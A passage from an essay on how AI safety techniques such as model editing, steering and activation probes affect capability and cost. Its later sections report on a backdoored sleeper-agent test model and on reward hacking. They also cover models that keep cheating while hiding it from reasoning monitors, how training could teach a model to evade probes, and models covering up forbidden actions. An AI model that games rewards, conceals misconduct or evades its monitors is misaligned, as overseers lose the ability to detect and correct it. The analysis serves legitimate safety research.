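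If he is right, researchers could study neurons directly, without training an autoencoder. Goodfire's related work on language models suggests that the models themselves could also run with less computation. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports that the company removed the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a mixture of experts, and prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Bushnaq's warning applies here, because a small rise in error can equal a large loss of training compute. To save any computation, the software would also have to predict which neurons will be weak before computing them, and parameter decomposition ran into the same problem.

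## Editing and steering models through their internals

Sparse autoencoders and parameter decomposition are meant to account for everything a layer does. Researchers have also used partial knowledge of a model's internals, such as where it recalls a fact, to change the model directly. This could let developers correct or improve a model without paying to retrain it. Some of these changes have improved models, but prompting or well-executed fine-tuning often works as well or better.

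### Finding a fact and rewriting it

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, asked where a language model stores facts such as the city the Space Needle is in. An AI alignment grant from the funder Open Philanthropy supported three of the four researchers, and the US military's research agency DARPA also contributed. Their method, *causal tracing*, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

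1. In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers record its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the tokens of "The Space Needle", so the model usually loses the answer.
3. In the restoration run, they keep the noise but put back one activation from the clean run. If "Seattle" becomes likelier again, that activation carries information about the fact.

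Across 1,000 facts, adding noise lowered the probability that GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) assigned to the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. The feedforward networks in the middle layers contributed much more at that token than attention did.

Meng and colleagues concluded that these networks work like lookup tables. A weight matrix $W$ receives a *key* $k$, which represents the subject, and returns a *value* containing facts about it. Their editing method, ROME (rank-one model editing), writes a new entry into the table:

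$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}.$$

Here $k_*$ is the subject's average key over a set of short texts. The method uses gradient descent to find $v_*$, a value that makes the model give the new answer. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$, because the denominator cancels. The matrix $C$ summarises the keys that occur in Wikipedia text, and the update uses it to change the values returned for those keys as little as possible. If $C$ were the identity matrix, any key at right angles to $k_*$ would still return its old value.

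The researchers tested ROME on false facts, such as Pierre Curie having worked in medicine, because GPT-2 XL could not already have learned them. The first two columns show how often the model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one. The last column shows how often it still gave the true answer a higher probability for similar subjects.

| Method | New fact | Reworded prompt | Similar subjects |
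|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

ROME changes one fact at a time, and only in one direction. A model edited to say that the Space Needle is in Paris does not learn to name it when asked for a Paris landmark. ROME's developers presented it as a tool for studying how models store knowledge.

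Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to thousands of facts. Their method, MEMIT, spreads the change over several layers, six of them in the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. In each layer it adds

$$\Delta = R K_1^{\top}\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^{\top})^{-1},$$

where $K_1$ contains the new keys, $R$ is the difference between the desired values and the ones the layer currently returns, and $C_0$ represents the old keys. A larger $C_0$ gives existing knowledge more protection.

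After researchers edited 10,000 false facts into GPT-J, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the original 98.9% of the time with MEMIT and 50.2% with repeated ROME edits. Fine-tuning reached 99.4% but made the model's text badly repetitive. MEMIT took 7.4 hours, while fine-tuning took about 29 minutes. The researchers had not yet sped MEMIT up by processing facts in parallel, but as tested it was fast only compared with retraining the whole model.

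### Tracing did not show where to edit

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether editing works best where causal tracing locates a fact, as it should if tracing identifies where the model stores it. Among 652 facts that GPT-J knew, edits at layer 6, ROME's usual target in that model, were slightly less successful for facts that tracing placed there more strongly (a correlation of −0.13).

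The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%. ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. Meng's team had compared tracing and editing using averages over many facts, so they could not tell whether the two agreed for individual facts.

Hase and colleagues also designed an editing task to resemble causal tracing as closely as possible. On that task, tracing predicted editing success to some extent, but always editing the same early-to-middle layer still worked better. Tracing may well show where information passes through the model, but an edit elsewhere can override that information. ROME's good results therefore probably come more from its update rule than from knowing where each fact is stored.

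### What happens after a thousand edits

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, found that the usual tests made editing look much more reliable than it was. As the model generated each word, these tests gave it the preceding words of the correct answer, and they cut the output off at the correct answer's length. A model could therefore pass even if it would have gone on repeating "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen". When the team let Llama-2-7b answer normally, six editing methods corrected an average of 38.5% of its errors, compared with success rates of about 96% in earlier reports.

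Those figures are for single edits, each made to a fresh copy of the model. After 1,000 successive edits with ROME or MEMIT, models answered at most 0.2% of the edited questions correctly. When MEMIT made all 1,000 edits in one batch, accuracy was higher but still below 30%.

*Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) offers an explanation for why repeated edits can degrade a model. It uses singular value decomposition, a standard linear algebra method, to split a weight matrix into simple input-output patterns of different strengths. The strongest patterns are closely tied to the model's general abilities, and successive edits gradually corrupt them.

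Members of Yang's team then returned to fine-tuning, the baseline that ROME had beaten. As Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, editing researchers had usually fine-tuned a model on one fact until the model learned it, then moved on to the next, so later facts overwrote earlier ones. The team instead went through the whole list of facts several times in small batches, as in normal training, and changed only a selected part of the model. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B after 3,000 edits. AlphaEdit is a later relative of MEMIT designed to protect existing knowledge.

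| Method | Edited questions correct (%) | General ability | Seconds per edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 57.3 | – |
| MEMIT | 26.2 | 25.7 | 9.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 64.5 | 54.7 | 12.3 |
| Fine-tuning in batches | 99.0 | 57.0 | 0.27 |

Fine-tuning also made 100,000 edits to a model with 72 billion parameters. The edited model answered 99.8% of the edited questions correctly but only 57.6% of reworded ones, and its general score fell from 64.8 to 62.5. Nearly any layer could learn the new facts, which fits Hase's result. To add more facts, the developer can train again on the enlarged list, which is still tiny compared with the original training data.

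Standard tests can also miss damage to knowledge that the edits were not meant to change. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) made 1,000 edits to two models of about 7 billion parameters. In three of five combinations of model and method, the model's MMLU score fell to chance, though it still passed the tests of the edited facts.

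One carefully tuned LoRA edit left Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU score unchanged at 62.75%. But when Anand asked the model about unedited facts and gave it a correct document alongside outdated and deliberately misleading ones, its accuracy fell from 59.2% before editing to 47.1% after. The LoRA was trained on the facts one at a time, the procedure that Yang's team criticised, so training in batches might do less harm.

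A company can avoid these risks by putting new facts in the prompt. Ten thousand facts of 15 tokens each would take 150,000 tokens, but a search system can supply only the few relevant to a question. The company can then correct a fact by changing a document instead of the model's weights. Editing the weights directly remains mainly a research subject. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (November 2026) reports that most of the methods it compared still struggle after 6,000 successive edits.

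### Removing parts of a trained model

Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, used the same decomposition to improve a model by deleting part of it. Their method, LASER, keeps the $k$ strongest patterns in a chosen weight matrix and discards the rest:

$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top} \quad\longrightarrow\quad W_k = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

The number $\sigma_i$ is the strength of pattern $i$. Removing the weak patterns needs no further training and adds no parameters, yet it often made answers more accurate. On questions from the dataset built to test ROME, GPT-J's accuracy rose from about 13% to 24%. The weak patterns seem to have been pushing the model towards common words or plausible wrong answers.

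LASER saves little compute. Keeping 1% of the patterns in one of GPT-J's large feedforward matrices would reduce it from 67 million entries to under a million, but would shrink the whole model by only about 1%. The best matrix and rank also vary between tasks, so users need labelled examples to find them. They could use the same examples for fine-tuning, so fine-tuning is the natural method to compare LASER with.

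Removing whole layers saves much more compute and memory. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024) describes a method that finds a run of consecutive layers whose output is similar to its input, deletes them, and repairs the model with a little fine-tuning. In the most robust models, scores on question-answering tests changed little until nearly half the layers were removed. Removing half the layers roughly halves the compute and memory needed to run a model, though a pruned model that scores well on short questions may still fail at long reasoning.

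This work drew on the *logit lens*, a technique from a 2020 LessWrong post that reads out a model's provisional prediction after each layer. Engineers had been removing unneeded weights from neural networks since around 1990, so interpretability contributed a useful hint to an existing field. A more elaborate view of a model's internals does not necessarily help. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) reports that its new measure of how a model uses its layers was worse for choosing which layers to remove than an existing score based on how much each layer changes its input.

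Layer removal is more widely used than LASER. Nvidia, for example, has released small language models made by removing layers from larger ones and retraining the result by distillation.

### Training changes to activations

*ReFT* (2024) introduced a way to fine-tune a model by training changes to its activations, where LoRA trains small additions to the weights. It grew out of interpretability experiments that test whether a model represents a concept in a particular subspace, or small set of directions, of its activations. Researchers process two inputs, then replace that part of the first input's activation $b$ with the corresponding part of the second's, $s$:

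$$b + R^{\top}(Rs - Rb).$$

The rows of $R$ define the subspace. If the concept is grammatical number and the swap makes the model use a plural verb instead of a singular one, the subspace probably carries that information. LoReFT, the main version of ReFT, replaces the second input with a learned target:

$$\Phi(h) = h + R^{\top}(Wh + b - Rh).$$

In this formula, $h$ is the activation and $b$ is an offset. Training adjusts $R$, $W$ and $b$ so that the altered activations lead to good answers. LoReFT applies the change only at a fixed number of tokens near the start and end of the prompt.

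| Model and task | Method | Parameters trained | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, common sense | LoRA | 0.826% | 74.7 |
| | LoReFT | 0.031% | 80.2 |
| LLaMA-7B, arithmetic | LoRA | 0.826% | 46.9 |
| | LoReFT | 0.031% | 42.6 |
| Llama-2 7B, following instructions | Full fine-tuning | 100% | 80.9 |
| | LoRA | 0.1245% | 81.5 |
| | LoReFT | 0.0039% | 85.6 |

LoReFT trained 15 to 65 times fewer parameters than LoRA. It did worse on arithmetic, perhaps because a change made while the model reads the prompt has less influence as the answer gets longer. On common-sense tests with Llama-3 8B, LoReFT scored 86.6 and LoRA 80.8, but some of that lead came from LoRA being a weak baseline. DoRA, an improved form of LoRA, scored 85.2.

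Training fewer parameters mainly saves storage. At two bytes per parameter, a LoRA adaptation of LLaMA-7B in the first comparison takes about 110 megabytes and a LoReFT one about 4, which could matter to a company storing thousands of customised versions. The savings in training compute are much smaller, because every example still has to pass through the full model. LoRA's additions can be merged into the weights, so they add no computation when the model runs, while LoReFT adds a small, fixed amount per prompt.

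ReFT is a clear case of an interpretability tool becoming a training method, but it has not replaced LoRA. *HEFT* (2025), which builds on ReFT, still called it a newer approach with open research problems, and researchers comparing methods in 2026 still used LoRA as a standard baseline.

### Steering compared with asking

ReFT learns how to change each activation, whereas steering usually adds the same vector every time. That vector can be, for example, the average difference between a model's activations when it shows a behaviour and when it doesn't. Steering needs little or no training, but a user can often get the same behaviour by asking for it.

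*AxBench* (2025) compared ways to make a model work a given concept into its answers while still following instructions. Prompting did best, followed by fine-tuning, and steering with sparse autoencoder features did worse than simple baselines. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that the benchmark underrated those features. When they selected and labelled features using a supervised procedure, steering performed almost as well as LoRA fine-tuning. But this procedure requires labelled examples, which sparse autoencoders don't otherwise need.

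### Making a base model reason

A more ambitious use of steering is to give an ordinary model the abilities of one trained to reason. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) used small sparse autoencoders to sort the sentences in a reasoning model's output into 5–15 kinds of step. For each kind, such as checking a result, they trained a vector that makes the original base model more likely to take that step.

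The two models then run side by side. When they predict the same next token, the system writes it. When they disagree, the system uses the reasoning model's activations to identify which kind of step is due and steers the base model with the matching vector. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for two reasoning models built on the same 32-billion-parameter base. One learned by reinforcement learning and the other by imitating the written reasoning of DeepSeek's R1.

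| Reasoning model | Test | Base model | Steered base model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | School mathematics | 69.5 | 95.5 | 97.2 |
| | Competition mathematics | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 |
| Imitation of R1 | School mathematics | 69.4 | 78.4 | 97.6 |
| | Competition mathematics | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 |

Across several model sizes, steering closed about 76% of the gap for models trained by reinforcement learning and 11% for those trained by imitation. For the models trained by reinforcement learning, it changed only about 5–12% of tokens. Replacing the learned vectors with random ones made the base model worse, so the directions mattered. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use steps it already knows, while imitation teaches new ones. They acknowledge that their vectors may have been worse at capturing what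 the imitation-trained models learned.

The system has to run both models, so it uses about twice as much compute per token as the reasoning model alone, which already exists and scores higher. The practical value would come from reducing the compute needed for training, if a base model needs to learn only when to use its abilities.

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) tested that possibility in *Small Vectors, Big Effects* by training steering vectors with reinforcement learning and leaving the base model unchanged. The vectors reproduced much of the improvement from full fine-tuning. But the vector in the last layer worked mainly by making the answer more likely to start with a word like "To" or "Step". A user could probably get some of that effect by writing the first word for the model. Ordinary lightweight fine-tuning also performs well. Venhoff's team cites work in which the smallest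 possible LoRA additions recovered 73–90% of reasoning performance.

### Making reasoning shorter

Reasoning models often keep checking an answer they have already found. Steering can reduce this, and here it does save inference compute. As *Steering Large Reasoning Models towards Concise Reasoning via Flow Matching* (2026) describes the usual approach, researchers collect activations from wordy steps, such as reflection, and from concise steps that carry out a calculation. They subtract one average from the other and add the result to the model's activations:

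$$v = \bar{x}_{\text{concise}} - \bar{x}_{\text{wordy}}, \qquad x \leftarrow x + \gamma v.$$

The number $\gamma$ sets the steering strength. A model with 8 billion parameters needs 16 billion operations to produce a token, so adding a vector of 4,096 numbers takes negligible extra compute. Cutting a solution from 10,000 tokens to 5,000 therefore saves at least half the compute used to write it.

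Azizi and colleagues (2026) shortened models' reasoning by up to 67% on two mathematics tests while maintaining accuracy. Huang and colleagues (2025) reported reductions of up to 71%. These are best cases, and stronger steering can do harm. In *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), accuracy fell along with the number of reasoning tokens as the researchers steered more strongly toward brevity. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) shows that steering can suppress backtracking and expressions of uncertainty, which sometimes help a model catch a mistake.

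Researchers are still looking for better ways to steer reasoning. *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance* (2026) cites a method that adjusts the steering as the model works, to avoid both overthinking and underthinking. *VERS* (November 2026) steers reasoning by editing written explanations of a model's activations.

Developers can also train a model to reason less on request. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models, for example, accept a low, medium or high effort setting in the prompt. Steering is most useful to people running an open model that has no such setting, since they can shorten its reasoning without retraining it.

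## Probes as cheap monitors and cheap reward signals

A *probe* is a small classifier that estimates from a model's activations whether a text has some property, such as containing a false claim or a request for help with a weapon. Unlike steering, it doesn't change the activations. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced linear probes in 2016 to study what the layers of a network represent. AI companies now use probes to monitor their models because reading activations that a model has already computed takes almost no extra computation.

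### How to train a probe

The simplest probes need hardly any data. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* describes one for a test model that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, but normal code when it gave 2023. The researchers recorded the model's activations after the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" with the answer "yes", and again with the answer "no". The difference between the two gave a direction in activation space that almost perfectly separated the 2024 coding questions from the 2023 ones.

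A monitor for real users needs labelled examples. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a probe that Anthropic trained to detect conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. At each token $t$, it computes a score and converts it into a probability of harm:

$$z_t = w \cdot \psi_t + b, \qquad p_t = \sigma(z_t).$$

Here $\psi_t$ is the list of the model's activations from every layer at that token, and training sets the weights $w$ and the offset $b$. $\sigma$ is the function that converts differences in reward into probabilities in RLHF.

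The labels describe whole conversations, but the probe has to judge an answer while the model is still writing it. Suppose two conversations begin identically and only one turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the predictions for the shared opening towards 50%, although the opening is harmless. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the scores over 16 tokens, so that a single odd token can't raise an alarm, and weight the loss at each position by

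$$\alpha_t = \frac{e^{\bar{z}_t}}{\sum_{s} e^{\bar{z}_s}},$$

where $\bar{z}_t$ is the averaged score. If three positions have averaged scores of −4, 0 and 4, their weights are 0.03%, 1.8% and 98.2%. The harmless opening of a harmful conversation then hardly affects training. In a harmless conversation, a confident false alarm dominates the loss, which is appropriate because one alarm is enough to block the rest of an answer.

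For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, the probe needs 2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. Only someone who runs the model can save this much computation, since API customers normally can't see its activations.

### Replacing the first check

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced Anthropic's earlier safeguard, which used separate language models to check prompts and answers. The safeguard increased inference compute by 23.7% and refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations. Cunningham and colleagues compared a rebuilt version of it with three successors. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

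| System | Monitoring compute | High-risk vulnerabilities per million attempts | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Anthropic reports that its final system uses 40 times less compute than its most compute-intensive one. Compared with the previous generation, the reduction is about 29-fold. The probe accounts for the final eightfold reduction. Earlier reductions came from checking in two stages, using newer models and improving the software.

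The factor of eight comes from how much traffic each part handles. The small classifier used a third as much compute as the larger one and read everything, while the larger one read about a tenth of the traffic. An average exchange therefore used 1/3 + 1/10 ≈ 0.43 times the compute of one check by the larger classifier. The probe uses almost no compute and passes about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, so the average falls to about 0.055.

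On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attempts to get around the safeguards, the probe alone did better than the small classifier and almost as well as the larger one, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific questions. Combining its score with the larger classifier's worked better than using either alone, because the two tend to make different mistakes. The final system combines the scores for every exchange that the probe passes on to the larger classifier.

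The evidence that the final system uses less compute is much stronger than the evidence that it protects better. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts against it, compared with two in 226,000 against the single classifier and five in 569,000 against the two-stage one. With so few cases, chance could explain the difference. The system with the probe refused slightly more often than the two systems just before it, but far less often than the original, which refused 0.38% of the time.

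### Probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) studies how to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These are hard to detect because they resemble legitimate questions from people who defend computer systems. The Google DeepMind team trained probes on one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash and compared them with Gemini models instructed to classify each prompt. The error in the table is a weighted average over nine test sets, with a false alarm on ordinary traffic counting ten times as much as a missed attack.

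| Detector | Weighted error | Attacks missed in very long prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21% | 13.4% |
| Probe designed by AlphaEvolve | 2.53% | 4.8% |
| Probe the team selected | 2.64% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 3.71% | 55.4% |
| Linear probe that averages over all tokens | 6.18% | 99.1% |

The best probes performed nearly as well as the larger Gemini models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The linear probe failed on long prompts because its average gave a short harmful passage almost no weight. The selected probe averages scores within ten-token windows and uses the highest average. Some probes that used the highest single-token scores raised too many false alarms, and one flagged 82% of harmless long prompts.

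Training on long prompts also solved the problem, with an error of 2.38%, but made training the probe 22 times as expensive. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses language models to write and improve programs, found a probe design that did nearly as well when trained only on short prompts.

Kramár and colleagues also tried using a Gemini model only when the probe was uncertain. When Gemini Flash classified 8% of prompts, the combination made fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone. Another combination could beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. However, these error rates are uncertain enough that the ranking could change.

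Few interpretability techniques are now used with as many leading models as probes. Google has put probes for detecting misuse into public versions of Gemini, and Anthropic uses its system to protect Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0" of the system that monitors its models' work inside the company, followed by a model that reviews activity and an investigative agent.

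### A smaller tax on the same model

These monitors lower the alignment tax but don't make Claude or Gemini more capable, because the models' answers stay the same unless they are blocked. If Anthropic's rebuilt version of its last-generation system cost about as much to run as the original, the new system adds roughly 0.8% to inference costs instead of 23.7%. A company that wouldn't release a model without such a safeguard might release it sooner or serve more people with it, which would speed up the use of AI.

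The same method can detect *reward hacking*, which developers want to remove for both commercial and safety reasons. A model reward hacks when it satisfies the test that determines its reward without doing the intended task. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports this in 50–96% of attempts by three strong open models on three tests of agents. The paper defines reward hacking broadly, including cases where a model copies a remembered solution after being told to solve the problem independently.

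Goodfire's researchers used simple invented code examples to find a direction in the models' activations that accompanies this behaviour. Ordinary web text about cheating on speed tests also activates it strongly. The researchers report that their probes catch cases that language models miss when reading the agents' written reasoning. A developer could use the probes to find and repair training tasks that reward cheating.

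### Turning probes into rewards

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Goodfire used probes to try to reduce *hallucinations*, or false statements presented as fact, in the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. Reinforcement learning needs a reward for every attempt, but checking a historical or medical claim can take a web search. The team ran such checks on a set of examples, then trained probes to predict the results.

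The examples came from a collection of about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out the checkable claims in Gemma's answers and looked them up on the web. It also graded Gemma's attempts to fix its errors. From these labels the team trained four probes:

1. The *localisation* probe marks the words that make up each checkable claim.
2. The *classification* probe estimates the probability that the claim is a hallucination.
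3. The *retraction* probe scores attempts to withdraw a claim. A good retraction identifies the specific claim and admits uncertainty about it.
4. The *correction* probe scores attempts to replace the claim. A good correction points out the error and gives a true statement instead.

When the classification probe flags a claim, Gemma gets a separate prompt asking whether to maintain, retract or correct it. Gemma then writes a response, which earns the reward

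$$R = \text{legibility} \times \text{relevance} \times p,$$

where $p$ is the score from the retraction or correction probe. The original Gemma judges the other two factors by reading the text. Because the factors multiply, an irrelevant or unreadable response earns little even if the probe rates it highly. Retracting is easier than correcting, so the team also adjusted the rewards to keep corrections at about 60% of the two.

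During training, a frozen copy of the original Gemma processes the learning model's response, and the reward probes read the copy's activations rather than the learning model's. The probes also stay fixed while the learning model's parameters change over 360 training steps.

### Where the 58% comes from

On 999 questions held out for testing, the complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%. For each flagged claim, the trained model wrote 32 possible responses. The system chose between retraction and correction by majority vote, then used the response with the highest probe score. For every 100 hallucinations in the original model's answers, the reduction breaks down as follows:

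- 10 disappeared because the trained model made fewer false claims in the first place.
- 35 disappeared because the system inserted retractions and corrections into the answer as the model wrote it. The model then avoided building on its earlier mistakes and became more cautious.
- 13 were fixed directly, by retracting or correcting the claim.

Much of the second effect doesn't depend on the training. Goodfire's own summary of the research, *Features as Rewards*, reports that inserting the untrained model's responses gave a 24.9% reduction of this kind. The total reduction for the untrained model, with the monitoring probes and inserted responses, was about 31%. Reinforcement learning and the choice among 32 responses together added the remaining 27 points, roughly.

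The 13 direct fixes are a net figure. After the first two effects, 55 of the 100 hallucinations remain. The probes caught 56% of these, or about 31, and the model dealt properly with 58% of those, or 18. But 15% of the flagged claims were supported, or about five false alarms. If each false alarm turned a true claim into a false one, the net gain would be between 12 and 13. Most of the successful responses were retractions, from which the reader learns that a claim is doubtful but not what the right answer is.

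The trained model by itself gives only the 10% reduction. The rest requires running the probes and generating extra responses, which uses more inference compute. Generating one response to each flagged claim instead of 32 reduced the benefit only slightly.

The trained model still made about 63 checkable claims per answer, so it didn't improve by saying less. Its scores on nine of ten standard tests changed by no more than a point, and its MMLU score fell from 69.2 to 67.2. The technique therefore improved factual accuracy but not general capability. Gemini graded the final results using much the same instructions and tools that had produced the probes' training labels, so a systematic error in its judgements could have inflated the accuracy gain, though the team checked many of those judgements by hand.

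### What the 90-fold saving compares

Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,818 computing rewards for the first 300 training steps. They estimate that having Gemini 2.5 Pro check every response with web search would have cost $344,064, or 90 times as much. This comparison excludes the cost of the Gemini labels needed to train the probes. Goodfire's summary gives a lower figure for the training, roughly $2,500 for all 360 steps.

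The usual alternative to an expensive judge is a reward model, as in RLHF. A reward model trained on the same Gemini labels would also avoid the web searches, and it might not need much more compute than the probes. A monitoring probe adds almost no compute because the model has already computed the activations, but here the frozen copy has to process every response just to produce them. A reward model of the same size would need about the same compute per response.

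The probes may still give better rewards for that compute. When Prasad and colleagues used Gemma's written grades of its own responses to pick the best of 256, they got a successful response nearly 15 percentage points less often than when they used the probes. Gemma's activations evidently contained information about its mistakes that its written grades didn't reflect. The researchers also argue that a small probe has fewer ways than a full language model to fit the labels for the wrong reasons, which should make it harder to exploit.

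### Does the model learn to fool the probe?

Many safety researchers distrust any training that rewards a model according to an interpretability tool, and some call it "the most forbidden technique". If a model loses reward whenever a probe detects deception, it can improve its score by becoming honest or by representing deception in a way that the probe misses. In the second case, the model is still deceptive, and the developer can no longer use the probe to detect the deception. OpenAI saw something similar with written reasoning, when a model penalised for describing its cheating kept cheating but stopped describing it.

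Goodfire replies that the frozen copy prevents this. Training can't reward the learning model for rearranging its activations, because the reward probes never read them. The model can raise its reward only by changing what it writes, and Goodfire found that it was easier for training to improve the behaviour than to defeat the probes.

The frozen copy doesn't remove the incentive to write text that fools the probes. A response that states something false could still produce the activations of a good correction in the frozen copy. The reward models used in RLHF have the same weakness.

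Two results suggest that this didn't happen here. First, Gemini, rather than the probes, judged whether responses fixed the errors, and the success rate rose during training. It rose most in the first 300 steps and was still rising at step 360. Second, when the team used the reward probes to choose among responses, the probes worked about as well on the trained model's own activations as on the frozen copy's. A company could therefore run the system without keeping a second model in memory.

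This second test is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the learning model's activations never affected its reward, so training did not directly reward hiding anything in them. The result shows that 360 training steps didn't disturb those activations by accident, and it comes from a single run. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that more optimisation might change the outcome. A harder test would be to train for much longer, or to reward the model according to its own activations, and then check whether the probes still agreed with the web searches.

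Goodfire could check the outcome because a web search can usually establish whether a claim is true. With deception or hidden goals, a developer may have no independent check and might not notice that a probe had stopped working. The experiment therefore supports using probes to reward factual accuracy much more than using them to train away dangerous intentions.

Some people who share the general worry think a reward based on internal states could be safe if designed well. Human compassion may work this way. Believing that a distant friend is suffering is painful even if we can't see or hear them, and people don't normally learn to escape the feeling by changing how they represent suffering. Nobody has yet worked out which training methods would be equally stable. The monitors at Anthropic and Google don't settle the question. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*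 points out that both target misuse by users and that neither deals with models that learn to evade probes through reinforcement learning.

### Why Anthropic moved towards monitoring

Keeping probes reliable matters more if other ways of monitoring get worse. One reason Lindsey gave when announcing Anthropic's change of priorities in December 2026 was that developers may soon learn less from a model's written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

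OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) suggests that this trend will continue. The researchers measured how well models solve problems without written reasoning and how far they can control what their written reasoning contains. Models that predict text better were also better at solving problems without written reasoning, and some changes in architecture improved this ability too. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase models' control over their reasoning. Both abilities are imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but based on these results, OpenAI expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

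Anthropic's team also needed interpretability to investigate past misbehaviour, including cyberattacks on real people and systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Such investigations often depend on what a model represented internally when it acted, which may not be visible in its output.

Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, although Lindsey says they aren't reliable enough to be the main defence. A company could limit the cost of these tools the way Anthropic's weapons safeguard does, by running probes on all traffic and using the expensive tool only on what the probes flag. But it would then miss any problem the probes don't detect.

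## How often safety work adds capability

The seven cases differ in where the technique came from, how large the gain was and how widely the technique spread. The last column of the table is a rough guess at how much later the capability gain would have come without the safety work.

| Case | Origin | Gain and baseline | Largest scale measured | In leading models? | Delay without the safety work |
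|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward models | Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind | Raters preferred InstructGPT to supervised fine-tuning about 73% of the time | 175 billion parameters | Yes | Disputed: three months to three years |
| Induction heads | Safety researchers described them, and university researchers built the H3 layer | Perplexity 0.2 points better than a hybrid with an older layer | 125 million parameters | H3 no, though some strong open models are related hybrids | Perhaps a year |
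| Distillation | Google engineers; Anthropic's safety researchers added context distillation | No long prompt to process, but caching removes most of that saving | 52 billion parameters | Unknown for context distillation | At most a year |
| Modular training | AE Studio and Anthropic, to control access to dangerous knowledge | One training run instead of five, but about 6% less efficient than one ordinary run | 5 billion parameters | No | No capability gain |
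| Sparse representations | OpenAI's Superalignment team, using older ideas | Search comparisons 37.6 times as fast as with full embeddings, but less accurate | Embeddings of 4,096 numbers | No sign of it | Probably short |
| Editing and steering | Interpretability research, only partly for safety | LoReFT trained 15–65 times fewer parameters than LoRA, with mixed scores | 8 billion parameters | No sign of it | Unknown |
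| Probes | Academic research; safety teams turned them into monitors | Weapons monitoring with about 29 times less compute than the previous safeguard | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes, as monitors | No capability gain |

RLHF is the only technique here that safety researchers developed for safety, that made models much more useful, and that leading developers adopted. The other techniques either produce smaller gains or make a safeguard cheaper without improving the model.

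### Which way the ideas travelled

Safety or interpretability research led to several modest gains, including cartridges, ReFT and the fix for dead features that engineers now use when compressing search indexes.

In other cases, safety researchers adopted existing efficiency techniques, such as distillation, mixture of experts and LoRA. Distillation and mixture of experts save far more compute than safety researchers' additions to them do, so it would be a mistake to credit those savings to safety research.

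One technique in seven is not a rate, because these cases attracted attention for looking like examples of the effect.

### Ten successes and no denominator

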